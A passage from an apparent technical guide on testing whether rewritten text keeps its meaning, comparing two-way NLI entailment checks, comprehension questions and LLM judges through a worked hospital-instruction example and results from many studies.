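The source entails V3, because any pressure below 80 is also below 90. V3 doesn't entail the source, and a pressure of 85 is again the counterexample, because a ward with a limit of 80 doesn't require anyone to stop there. V5 and V6 fail in the other direction. A ward that enforced either one would also be enforcing the source, but the source doesn't require a nurse to stop when the pressure drops from 140 to 135, or to call the doctor.

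| Output | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? | Compared with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, faithful rewording | yes | yes | equivalent |
| V2, "should" | yes | no | weaker |
| V3, 80 | yes | no | weaker |
| V4, "continue" | no, contradicts it | no, contradicts it | incompatible |
| V5, no threshold | no | yes | stronger |
| V6, added doctor | no | yes | stronger |

(A strict logician might object to the entry for V4. If the pressure never falls below 90, a nurse can obey both rules. Most readers would still call them contradictory, because they think of the case that the rules are about.)

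Four of the errors run in only one direction. A check that tests only whether the source entails the output misses V2 and V3, and one that tests only the reverse misses V5 and V6. Tools borrowed from research on summaries often check only whether the source supports the summary, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Even a tool that does this perfectly could pass an instruction whose "must" has become "should".

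### How a condition reverses strength

V3 is weaker than the source because its condition is stronger. As a plain report, "The pressure is below 80" entails "The pressure is below 90" and is therefore the stronger claim. After "if", the order reverses, because a rule whose condition is harder to meet applies less often and so requires less.

The same reversal explains V5. Shortening "The pressure fell below 90" to "The pressure fell" loses information, but cutting "below 90" from the rule's condition makes the rule apply more often, so V5 is shorter than the source but requires more of the nurse. You therefore can't tell from the omitted words alone whether an omission weakens or strengthens a text.

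Negation also reverses the direction. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) point out in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* that "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Similarly, "The nurse gave morphine" entails "The nurse gave an opioid", while "The nurse must not give opioids" entails "The nurse must not give morphine". Two reversals cancel out, as when "not" appears inside an "if" clause. "The nurse must continue if the pressure does not fall below 80" is stronger than the same rule with 90, because it also covers pressures between 80 and 90.

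### What NLI models learn

Working through examples by hand is slow, so testers use NLI models. These models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the labels follow a looser standard than logic does. In strict logic, premises entail a conclusion when every interpretation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). Annotators instead judge what a sensible reader would accept, and they don't always agree.

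Given "The nurse hung a new bag and opened the clamp", most people would accept "The patient is receiving an infusion", although the IV line might be blocked. An NLI model trained on such judgements may pass an output that states as fact something the source only made likely.

The looser standard also has an advantage. V1 replaces "infusion" with "drip", and it arguably fails the strict test because a pump can deliver an infusion without a drip. But someone who knows the ward would see that both words refer to the same thing. The "yes" entries for V1 in the table depend on that knowledge.

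The models' accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tested six models trained on MNLI, a dataset that covers many kinds of text. The models labelled 87–91% of new MNLI pairs correctly, but only 27–53% of the pairs in ANLI, which people wrote to fool such models.

### Two passes and one verdict

An NLI model reads two texts together, a premise and a hypothesis, and computes a probability for each of the three labels. A two-way check works as follows:

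1. The tester enters the source as the premise and the edited output as the hypothesis, and records the label.
2. The tester swaps the texts and records the second label.
3. A rule combines the two labels into a verdict.

The strict rule passes a pair only if both labels are entailment. A lenient rule passes any pair without a contradiction, which would let through V2, V3, V5 and V6. Keeping both labels is more useful than keeping just the verdict, because entailment followed by neutral suggests that the output is weaker than the source, and the reverse order suggests that it is stronger.

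Some measures combine the two probabilities instead. Averaging them is a poor way to detect errors that appear in only one direction, because a high score can offset a low one. Suppose V2 gets an entailment probability of 0.96 in the first pass and 0.12 in the second. The average is 0.54, which passes a threshold of 0.5 even though the second pass found the error. The lower probability, 0.12, would fail.

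Requiring two entailments also makes false alarms more common. If a model labels each direction correctly nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a pair with the same meaning passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A pair in which entailment fails in one direction passes at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. The check then has a specificity of 0.81 and a sensitivity of at least 0.91, which seems a sensible trade for a hospital if someone reads the flagged texts.

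With a long text, a tester can split the output into single claims and check each one against the whole source, then split the source and check its claims against the whole output. But splitting can separate a rule from its condition, leaving a claim the source doesn't make, such as "The nurse must stop the infusion."

### The Mutual Implication Score

The Mutual Implication Score is a ready-made measure of this kind, which uses the predictions of NLI models in both directions. Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, used it to evaluate systems that make formal sentences informal. They report a Spearman correlation with human ratings on such rewrites of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical.

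That correlation is high for an automatic measure, judging by Sai and colleagues' results for other metrics. But a measure can rank bad rewrites below good ones overall and still give V2 a nearly perfect score. A correlation also doesn't provide a threshold, sensitivity or specificity.

Babakov and colleagues evidently didn't think the score was enough, since they added a separate check for details such as names, times and addresses. Their test sentences came from dialogues in which people book or order things, where a lost address ruins the message. The check converts both texts to a standard form, so that "six" matches "6" and "nine in the morning" matches "9am", then calculates the share of the source's details that the rewrite keeps.

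The team needed such checks because 369 of the 1,100 machine-written informal sentences they started with didn't mean the same as the formal originals. They rewrote those 369 by hand.

For the ward instruction, checking that the number 90 is still present would flag V3 and V5 and pass V1. This check takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on how well an NLI model handles conditions. It should require an exact match. Babakov and colleagues' program gives partial credit for similar character strings, so it would give "80" some credit as a match for "90".

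### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Mutual entailment can also sort many texts by meaning. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, describe its use in semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. The procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Attach the question to each answer, so that "Canberra" becomes a usable claim.
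3. Compare each answer with the groups formed so far. If it and a group's answers entail each other, it joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

If seven of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital give Canberra, two give Sydney and one gives Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. If all ten give the same city, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. High entropy is a sign that the model may be wrong.

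In logic, if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. An NLI model's labels don't always follow that rule, so the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.

The method suits open generation, where a tester could compare the groups of answers before and after an edit. But a new group doesn't necessarily mean an error. Ilia and Aziz give the example of "What is a date?", for which an answer about fruit and one about the calendar belong in separate groups, though neither is wrong.

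Hoche and colleagues divide methods like semantic entropy into an operator, which compares two answers, and an aggregator, which combines the comparisons into one number. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on aggregators and used existing operators. To test this, they kept the aggregators and replaced only the operators with their own encoder, the one trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact.

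The change improved 120 of 126 comparisons, covering seven methods on 18 combinations of model and dataset. For semantic entropy, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The change also cut the time needed to compare 20 answers from 1.18 seconds to 0.03 seconds, because an NLI model must process the answers in pairs while an encoder processes each one once. A tester who gets poor results should therefore examine how the check compares two texts before refining the statistics that use those comparisons.

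### Answers of unequal length

Hoche and colleagues traced part of the problem to differences in length. For each of 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest and longest correct answers a model had given. One pair was "Charles Darwin." and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859." The entailment probability for these pairs, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29.

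The low score is partly right by the strict standard, because the short answer doesn't mention 1859 and so can't entail the long one. If that were the only problem, the long answer would still entail the short one and the average would be about 0.50. The average was 0.29, so the probability that the long answer entails the short one was at most 0.58. The model was probably struggling with fragments, since a bare name claims nothing by itself. Hoche and colleagues found a score of 0.27 when they compared full sentences with bare reference answers such as "Paris".

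Writing fragments out as full sentences before the check should help with that part. Whether the extra date should count against a pair depends on the task. Hoche and colleagues' encoder gave the same pairs 0.80, which is better when the task is to decide whether two answers name the same author. On the ward, an encoder that is insensitive to extra details might also miss the added call to the doctor in V6.

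### Accusations and expectations treated as facts

NLI models can also label a claim as entailed when the source only attributes it to somebody. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had two language models extract statements from 30 short texts, half about social situations (from the SocialIQA dataset) and half about everyday events (from COPA). People then labelled each statement as stated in the text, deducible from it, or wrong. The table shows how often an NLI model trained on MNLI labelled the statements in each group as entailed.

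| Texts | Extracting model | Stated | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | GPT-4o mini | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| COPA | Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 39% | 18% |
| SocialIQA | GPT-4o mini | 95% | 58% | 86% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 17% | 0% |

The NLI model was reliable on statements made in the texts. The percentages for wrong statements are unstable because people marked few statements as wrong, but the individual errors are informative. The model inferred from "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" that the girl steals. When a man anticipated cold weather on his trip, it inferred that he experiences cold weather. It also gave a high entailment score to the incomplete sentence "Bar is at", apparently because the words appeared in the source.

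An edit that changes "The patient reportedly refused the drug" to "The patient refused the drug" might pass the entailment test in the first direction. It may also pass in the second if the model gives little weight to "reportedly". Changes to who vouches for a claim should therefore have their own test cases.

The NLI model also wrongly gave a high contradiction score to the statement that Jesse has homework to do, when the text said, "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study." De Santis and colleagues suggest that "even though" caused the error. Polite letters often use such clauses to acknowledge the reader's position before making a request, so a politeness edit could trigger the same error in rewrites that preserve meaning.

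### Negation, then and now

One severe failure on record involves negation. Geiger and colleagues built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs in which a single word becomes more general or more specific. In 1,202 of the pairs, a "not" reverses the direction of entailment. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

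After training on SNLI, an NLI dataset built from photo captions, BERT correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of those with it, where guessing would give 50%. BERT had clearly learned that flowers are plants, but it labelled the negated pairs almost exactly as if the "not" were absent. SNLI has only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, but adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, barely changed the result.

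After training on some of the negated pairs, BERT labelled 90.0% of negated pairs correctly, even though it had not seen their word pairs in that training. Its accuracy on SNLI stayed almost the same. The 2.2% therefore reflects how people trained these models in 2020, not a permanent limit. Anyone using an NLI classifier can use a few dozen pairs like these to test how well it handles negation.

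A two-way check is robust to this mistake. The correct labels for the plants and flowers pair are entailment in one direction and neutral in the other. A model that ignores "not" swaps them, but one label is still neutral, so the pair still fails. If a model ignores the effect of "if", it may wrongly label V3 as stronger than the source, but the check still flags V3. A one-way check would pass or fail such pairs for the wrong reason.

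### Labels that change under paraphrase

If two sentences are equivalent, any text that entails one entails the other. Arakelyan and colleagues tested whether NLI models follow this rule. They took premise-hypothesis pairs that a model had labelled correctly and had another language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept only the paraphrases for which the NLI model itself predicted entailment in both directions between paraphrase and original. Then they replaced the hypothesis with each paraphrase and ran the NLI model again.

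On MNLI, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the label in 12.9% of cases on average. On the other datasets the average was 23.7%, and the worst combination of model and dataset reached 57%. A single paraphrase would change the label less often.

These models' verdicts are therefore inconsistent with their own predictions of equivalence, so a flag may result from an unlucky choice of words in the edited output. Running the check on several paraphrases of the output would expose unstable verdicts, provided the paraphrases preserve its meaning. Stability across datasets is a separate problem; Frias found that his NLI-based repair did worse on a new set of rewrites.

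Two annotators in the study read 100 of the paraphrases that had passed the two-way check and judged 99% of them equivalent to the originals, so a pass was trustworthy on these short sentences. The figure doesn't show how many damaged paraphrases the check would catch, because the language model may have produced few of them.

### Putting the definition in a prompt

A large language model can also judge entailment if a prompt specifies what counts as entailment. *TriQua* (2026) includes such a prompt for checking small factual claims extracted from a text. The model must reject a claim that drops a condition such as "if" or a qualifier such as "might", but it may accept one that drops a date, place or instrument if the core action stays the same.

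Those instructions are sensible for checking in one direction, since a plain report without its date still follows from the text. They would be risky in a check on rewrites, where losing the date of an appointment can matter as much as losing a condition. They can also fail when the lost detail is part of a condition. Suppose a rule applies "if the pressure falls below 90 at night". Dropping "at night" extends the rule to the whole day, so the source no longer entails the new rule. A prompt for the ward would also need to state that "must" and "should" differ.

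*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that resembles searching for counterexamples by hand. The paradox is that someone can be crossing a road without ever getting across, so "was crossing" doesn't entail "crossed". Before giving a label, the model must list three situations in which the action in the premise occurs but the result in the hypothesis doesn't. For V2, one such situation would be that a nurse may use her own judgement below 90. A person can check that situation more easily than a label alone, whether or not the prompt makes the labels more accurate.

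### What perfect mutual entailment leaves out

Even a perfect entailment check would miss some kinds of meaning. Adding "damn" before "infusion" changes the tone of the instruction but not its truth conditions. Missing that change is fine when the edit is meant to alter politeness, but an edit meant only to shorten a text needs a separate check for tone.

Emphasis can change while the truth conditions stay the same. If every death counts as caused by the operation, "Nine in ten patients survive this operation" and "One in ten patients dies from this operation" describe the same odds. But a patient deciding whether to consent may react to them differently.

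Equivalent sentences can also differ in implicature, which is what a reader infers from the wording beyond what the text entails. "She is ninety and lives alone" and "She is ninety but lives alone" are true in the same circumstances, but the second suggests that living alone at that age is surprising or worrying. An edit that changed "and" to "but" throughout a set of patient notes could pass every entailment test and still change how staff see the patients.

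Implicature can cause false alarms too. "Could you stop the infusion?" is literally a question about ability, so it neither entails "You must stop the infusion" nor follows from it. On a ward, everyone would understand it as a request. Politeness edits produce many sentences like this, and a tester has to decide what each one requests before checking it, which is hard because "could you" may or may not leave the nurse free to refuse.

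The strict definition also makes any two mathematical truths equivalent, because neither can be false. "2 + 2 = 4" is then equivalent to Fermat's last theorem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make the related point that a proof can be highly informative even though its conclusion already follows from the axioms. An edit could replace one step of a worked solution with an unrelated theorem and still pass a strict test. An NLI model would probably label that pair neutral, because most annotators would, so the looser standard works better here.

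"Give 20 mg" and "Give a fifth of 100 mg" require the same dose, so a perfect two-way entailment check would pass the pair. But the second version leaves the nurse to do the arithmetic, and the check can't show how many nurses would get it wrong. To find out, someone has to give nurses the text and ask them for the dose.

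## Comprehension questions

Asking nurses what dose they would give is a small comprehension test, and the same idea works as a general check on meaning:

1. Someone writes questions about the source.
2. A reader, who can be a person or a language model, answers them from the source.
3. A reader who sees only the edited output answers the same questions.
4. The tester counts the answers that changed.

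A change in wording affects the result only if it changes an answer. If you ask what to do with the infusion at a pressure of 85, a reader of V1 will answer "stop it" and a reader of V4 will answer "continue it". The source and its faithful rewording therefore lead to the same answer, and the reversal leads to a different one. Cosine similarity usually fails to make this distinction.

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that translate sign-language weather forecasts into text. The systems scored similarly on BLEU, which measures word overlap. But when a language model answered multiple-choice questions from the translations, it got 75.2% right with one system and 68.5% with the other, with the largest gap on questions about numbers. QuestEval, an automatic metric that Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) describe in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute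 Transfer Metrics*, also uses questions, and compares the answers from a source with those from an output.

### Questions for the ward instruction

Four questions cover most of the content of the source sentence.

| Question | Answer from the source | Outputs with another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | the nurse | none |
| What does the nurse do with the infusion? | stops it | V4 (continues it) |
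| Below what pressure does the rule apply? | 90 | V3 (80), V5 (not stated) |
| Is the action required or recommended? | required | V2 (recommended) |

V1 passes all four questions, and V2 to V5 each fail one. V6 also passes all four, because it only adds to the source. To detect the addition, the tester needs a question written from V6, such as "Whom must the nurse call?" The answer is "the doctor" from V6 and "not stated" from the source. A full check therefore needs questions written from the source, to find lost or altered content, and from the output, to find additions.

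A broad question about the source can sometimes reveal an addition. For example, a reader of V6 who is asked what the nurse must do at a pressure of 85 may answer "stop the infusion and call the doctor". This answer reveals the addition only if the tester counts the extra duty as a difference. The question wouldn't reveal an unrelated addition, such as "Visitors must leave at eight."

A question about a specific situation can test several details at once. "The pressure is 85. What must the nurse do?" can expose V2, V3, V4 and V6, and the same question about a drop from 140 to 135 exposes V5. The word "must" is essential because if the tester asks what the nurse *would* do at 85, readers of V2 will probably answer that she would stop the infusion, as readers of the source would.

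### People reading simplified texts

Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) used this method on news articles in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* They prepared 11 versions of 60 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions: the original, a simplification by a human editor, and the outputs of nine automatic systems. Each of 112 native English speakers read six passages, all in the same version. The original and the human simplification served as controls.

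The wrong options included a plausible misreading of the passage. The researchers also added a fifth option for questions the passage didn't answer, so that readers could report missing information instead of guessing. The table shows some of the results.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% |
| Human simplification | 77.2% |
| MUSS (supervised), the best system | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT | 74.4% |
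| ControlSup (grade 5), the second-worst system | 67.8% |
| Keep It Simple, the worst system | 20.5% |

Keep It Simple cut the passages to about half their length, and its readers marked almost two thirds of the questions as unanswerable. The test clearly detects damage on this scale. The best system's result is only four questions out of 180 below the original's, and only one person answered each question for each version, so chance could easily explain the difference.

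Interpreting the "unanswerable" option also requires the controls. Agrawal and Carpuat stress that readers chose it for at least 14% of questions even with the best system. But readers also chose it for 12–14% of questions about the human-written texts, where the answer should have been available. Most of the 14% may therefore reflect difficult questions or cautious readers.

Comprehension scores also depend on how easy a text is to read. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, texts simplified by Google's Gemini models, or both. Those who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

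A gain like this can occur even when a rewrite changes the meaning. If the rewrite helps 15 readers in 100 to understand a passage and misleads another 10, the score still rises by 5 points. Accuracy on some questions was lower after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was random variation or distortion. A tester should therefore examine the results question by question. Readers should also have the text in front of them when they answer, so that a forgotten number isn't mistaken for one the edit changed. In the study's groups without access to the text, accuracy was up to about 9 points lower for both versions.

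### Models as readers

Language models can answer the questions much more cheaply than people can. When Agrawal and Carpuat gave their test to a question-answering model, its ranking of the nine systems correlated at 0.84 with the human ranking. Without one of the systems, Keep It Simple, the correlation was 0.74, and the model couldn't reliably separate systems with similar scores.

Unlike a person, a model can answer from both texts without remembering the first. *Telegraph English* (2026), which tests a method for compressing prompts, counts an error when a model answers correctly from the original but wrongly from the rewritten text. This excludes questions that were too hard to begin with, but not random mistakes. A model that is right nine times in ten, independently each time, would produce such an "error" on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of questions even if the two texts were identical. Running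 the test twice on the original measures this background rate.

*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes TREQA, a metric that uses models for every step. A language model writes questions about a paragraph from a literary text. A model then answers them from each of several translations and from a trusted reference translation, and a trained scorer rates how well the answers match. The main test was how often TREQA gave a higher score to the translation an expert preferred, across 180 comparisons where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also varied whether the model writing the questions could see the translations being tested.

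| Model writing the questions | Without seeing the translations | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.4% | 64.4% |

COMET, the trained metric from the section on embeddings, scored 62.2%, five comparisons fewer than the best TREQA result. On a second dataset, with questions drawn from the original-language text, TREQA agreed with experts less than half the time for French novels and, in most settings, for German novels. These figures don't directly measure how well TREQA detects changed facts, because the experts may have preferred some translations for their style, which questions about content would miss.

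*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) provides a more direct test by deliberately altering translations of COVID-19 texts in eight ways. Its system writes questions from the English source only, answers them from both the source and a back-translation, and averages the word overlap between the answers. The average was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for negations and opposites, so the method responded far more strongly to changes like V4 than to harmless ones.

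It had difficulty with intensifiers and with additions that the researchers considered already implied. Some of these changes affect the meaning more than their labels suggest. An example in the instructions for creating harmless additions changes "patient" to "adult patient" in a rule about who should stay away from the clinic, so the rule no longer covers children.

The differences were much smaller with real translation errors. The average overlap was 0.74 for translations without errors and 0.69 for those with critical ones. A rule based on this overlap correctly accepted or rejected translations 75.8% of the time. A rule with a threshold of five changed answers was right 74.2% of the time, but it must have accepted nearly every translation, because each had only 3.4 questions on average. So 75.8% is probably only slightly better than accepting every translation.

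Showing people the answers may be more useful than averaging them. In a second study, *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations, half of which were safe to share, were safe. Participants who saw a table of questions with both sets of answers decided correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for those who saw a back-translation and 64.7% for those who saw highlighted errors. The difference between the table and the back-translation was not statistically significant. Participants with the table were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

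### Questions that miss the altered detail

A question can expose a change only if its answer depends on the altered detail. Suppose a paragraph has 20 details worth checking, the edit changes one, and the tester asks about three chosen at random. The chance of catching the change is 15%, even if every reader answers perfectly. Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge that their three questions per passage don't measure completeness.

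The topics of the questions also matter. Nearly half of the questions in *AskQE* ask for a quantity or a definition, which makes them better suited to testing V3 than V2. Testa and colleagues sort their questions into actions, locations, numbers, objects, people, time and weather. A tester who copied this list would have no category for obligation and might never ask the question that exposes V2.

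The obvious remedy is to write a question for every actor, action, number, condition and obligation in both texts. For a long letter this could mean dozens of questions, each of which a reader has to answer from both texts. Showing the question writer both texts can save work by focusing the questions on the differences, but the writer may then build the error into a question. For example, "What must the nurse do if the pressure falls below 80?" is a natural question about V3, but its answer is the same in the source. Fernandes and colleagues found questions with errors built into them in this way.

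In tests of TREQA, models that wrote questions and answers together often copied the answers from whichever translation came first, so TREQA's accuracy depended heavily on the order of the translations. Having a model answer the questions again from the trusted text alone reduced the problem but required another round of answers.

### Answers from background knowledge

Readers don't always take their answers from the text. A nurse who has worked with a limit of 90 for years may answer "90" after reading V3, and the error goes undetected. A language model can do the same if a fact is common in its training data.

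Guidroz and colleagues excluded people who had a background in the text's subject, after pilot studies suggested that expertise could distort the results. That suits a study of general readers, but a hospital testing an instruction used by nurses needs to include nurses. It could instead ask them to point to the words that support each answer, though this takes longer. A researcher testing the edit rather than a particular letter can also use unusual values, such as a limit of 83, which readers are unlikely to supply from memory.

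Testa and colleagues filter the questions instead. They give a model each question and its five options without the text, and reject the question if the model answers correctly. Of 2,294 questions about weather forecasts, 1,471 passed, and another 424 passed with new wrong options. Further checks left 1,373. Random guessing would get about 459 of the original 2,294 right, so the filter probably rejected many sound questions too.

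For the ward instruction, this filter could remove the most important question. A model asked whether the nurse is required or merely advised to stop the infusion may well guess "required", because hospital rules are usually mandatory. A better test for such a question is whether the reader's answer changes when V2 replaces the source. This requires the tester to prepare damaged versions in advance.

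### Deciding whether two answers match

If readers answer in their own words, someone still has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is the original problem on shorter texts. A common measure is word-level F1, which combines the share of each answer's words that appear in the other. Compared with "stop the infusion", the paraphrase "halt the drip" scores 0.33 because the two share only "the", while the opposite instruction, "continue the infusion", scores 0.67.

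*CLEV* (2025) found that BERTScore, which compares embeddings, accepted too many wrong answers and generally agreed less with human verdicts than exact matching did. Language models did better than both. In *SciEGQA* (2025), the majority vote of several models matched human verdicts on 184 of 200 answers.

Incomplete answers are harder to grade. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. They agreed on 84% of the answers when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same grade, but on only 69% when these counted as different grades. V5 produces incomplete answers, such as "if the pressure falls" instead of "if the pressure falls below 90".

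Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, since a program only has to compare the chosen options. For obligation, the options could be "required", "recommended", "optional", "forbidden" and "not stated". Writing good options takes work, and a reader who guesses will sometimes be right. The tester can write questions about the source once and reuse them for every edited output of the same prompt. But the tester has to write new questions about additions for each output, so errors like V6 take the most work to find.

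## Language models as judges

A language model can also compare the source and the edited output directly, without a set of questions. A model prompted to rate or compare texts is called an LLM judge. The tester can specify in ordinary language that a softer tone is fine but a softer obligation is not, which isn't possible with cosine similarity.

### What the judge sees and returns

A judge of meaning needs to see both texts. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges miss faults when they can't see the evidence. V3 is a simple case, because "below 80" looks fine until it is compared with the source. The judge doesn't need to know which text is which. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) gave two judges each pair in random order without telling them which text was edited or what the edit was meant to change, so they couldn't simply confirm what he expected.

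The simplest method is to ask the judge for a yes-or-no answer. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this format to check rewordings of test questions, some in a polite or formal tone. Two judges had to agree that the original and the rewording were interchangeable, with no constraint added or removed, and an NLI model had to find entailment in both directions. On 1,072 pairs, human reviewers agreed with the result 97–98% of the time. They reviewed only rewordings that had passed, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity.

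A weak judge does much worse with a similar prompt. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) told a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to be strict and wary of negations. They tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It passed 57% of the pairs that people considered at least very similar. Of all the pairs it passed, people had rated 36% below that level.

The other common format is a rating, which carries more information but needs a threshold. Ratings also depend on the scale used. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Changing only the scale, for example from 1–7 to 0–100, shifted a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points after conversion to a seven-point scale.

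Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges decide whether answers to difficult questions matched the known correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they differed greatly in leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and detailed prompts lowered it by 29 points. Suppose two judges each make 20 errors in 600 verdicts, and the first passes 16 wrong answers while the second passes 4. The second is much safer for a hospital, although both are equally accurate.

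### One score or a list of items

With a holistic prompt, the judge gives one score for the whole comparison. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) uses a 0–100 scale whose top band, from 76, is for texts with the same core idea, information, subject matter and context. V2 ("should") and V3 (80) share their subject and almost all their information with the source, so a judge could reasonably give either a score in the 90s.

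An itemised prompt asks about each kind of content separately. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a model has to answer whether two sentences assert the same facts, with the same numbers and entities, and whether one has a broader scope. It also has to name any qualification that changed, such as a missing condition, a lost hedge or a shift in modality, the category that includes "must" and "should". A similar list for the ward instruction would give these results:

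| Item | Source | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and things | nurse, infusion, pressure | same | same |
| Action | stop | same | same |
| Numbers | 90 | same | **80** |
| Condition | if the pressure falls below the limit | same | same |
| Negation | none | same | same |
| Obligation | required | **recommended** | same |
| Cause and effect | none stated | same | same |
| Additions and omissions | – | none | none |

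V2 and V3 each fail one item out of eight. Averaging the items would give both 0.875 and hide the error again, so a single difference should be enough to flag the pair. The item on cause and effect doesn't matter for this sentence, but it would catch a letter that changed "the rash appeared after the injection" to "the injection caused the rash".

A judge can miss an error if the list has no item for it. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of shorthand that language models develop among themselves, has a judge compare who does what to what, where, how much and how many. The judge's prompt has no item for obligation, so V2 might pass. The prompt also allows added detail that doesn't contradict the intended meaning, so V6, with its extra call to the doctor, might pass too. The equivalence prompt in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) would suit the ward better,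 because it rules out added and removed requirements.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which studied judges that evaluate answers about images, provides some evidence for itemising. It found that judges often identified an error in their written justification but didn't lower the score enough. Separate verdicts would keep such an error visible. But it also found that prompts with several axes tended to make judges too sensitive to harmless differences, so an itemised check will probably catch more damage and also raise more false alarms.

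Aksoy and colleagues itemised claims more mechanically. They had the model Gemma 4 process each document separately, listing its claims as triples of subject, relation and object, and a program counted exact matches. Identical documents scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because Gemma described the same sentence differently each time. For example, it called the same ship "the half-built sloop" one time and "Stork" another. A judge should therefore be given both texts together when it fills in the list.

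### One altered sentence in a document

The main experiment by Aksoy and colleagues tested how judges score two documents that differ in one sentence. They took English Wikipedia articles and altered a sentence near the middle of each in one of three ways:

- They negated it by inserting "not".
- They replaced a name, place, language or date with another of the same kind from the same article.
- They swapped "and" and "or".

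They then placed zero to nine sentences before the altered sentence and zero to nine after it, which gives 100 combinations. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Seven judges, three alterations, two kinds of surroundings and 100 combinations made 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 documents. The judges were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

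All seven judges gave the lowest average scores to negation, higher ones to replaced names and the highest to swapped conjunctions, but the size of the differences varied between judges. With the original surrounding text, GPT-4o scored negation 37 points below a swapped conjunction, while the GPT-5.6 models scored it only 5 or 6 points below. For a single sentence compared with its negation, the average score was 18 with both GPT-4o and Gemma, and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

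Position mattered much less for most judges. GPT-4o and Gemma penalised a change in the first half of a document more than one in the second half, by up to 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma. For the other judges, the difference was at most about one point in the original surroundings.

Every judge gave higher scores to longer documents. This is unsurprising if the judge treats similarity as a proportion, because changing one sentence out of 19 leaves about 95% of the sentences identical. But the judges differed widely on longer documents too. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high.

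Unrelated surrounding text raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues think related sentences make a change look worse because they can contradict it. For example, the claim that O'Hare is *not* busier than Midway conflicts with an article that describes O'Hare as a major airline hub, but not with an article about a film.

Changing the prompt also changed the scores. Removing the descriptions of the four score bands raised Gemma's average for negated sentences from 81 to 91. A stricter scale, which reserves its top level for completely equivalent texts, lowered that average to 64, but Gemma still put 75% of the documents with a swapped "and" or "or" in the top level.

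The study measures how scores respond to a change, not whether they are correct. A score of 95 may fairly reflect how similar two long documents are, even if one sentence has been reversed. The main experiment also contains no faithful rewordings, so it can't show whether a judge would score V1 above V4. The negations always insert "not", so a judge could lower its score in response to that word alone. The researchers didn't test changes of obligation, and the only quantities they changed were dates.

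### Comparing sentence by sentence

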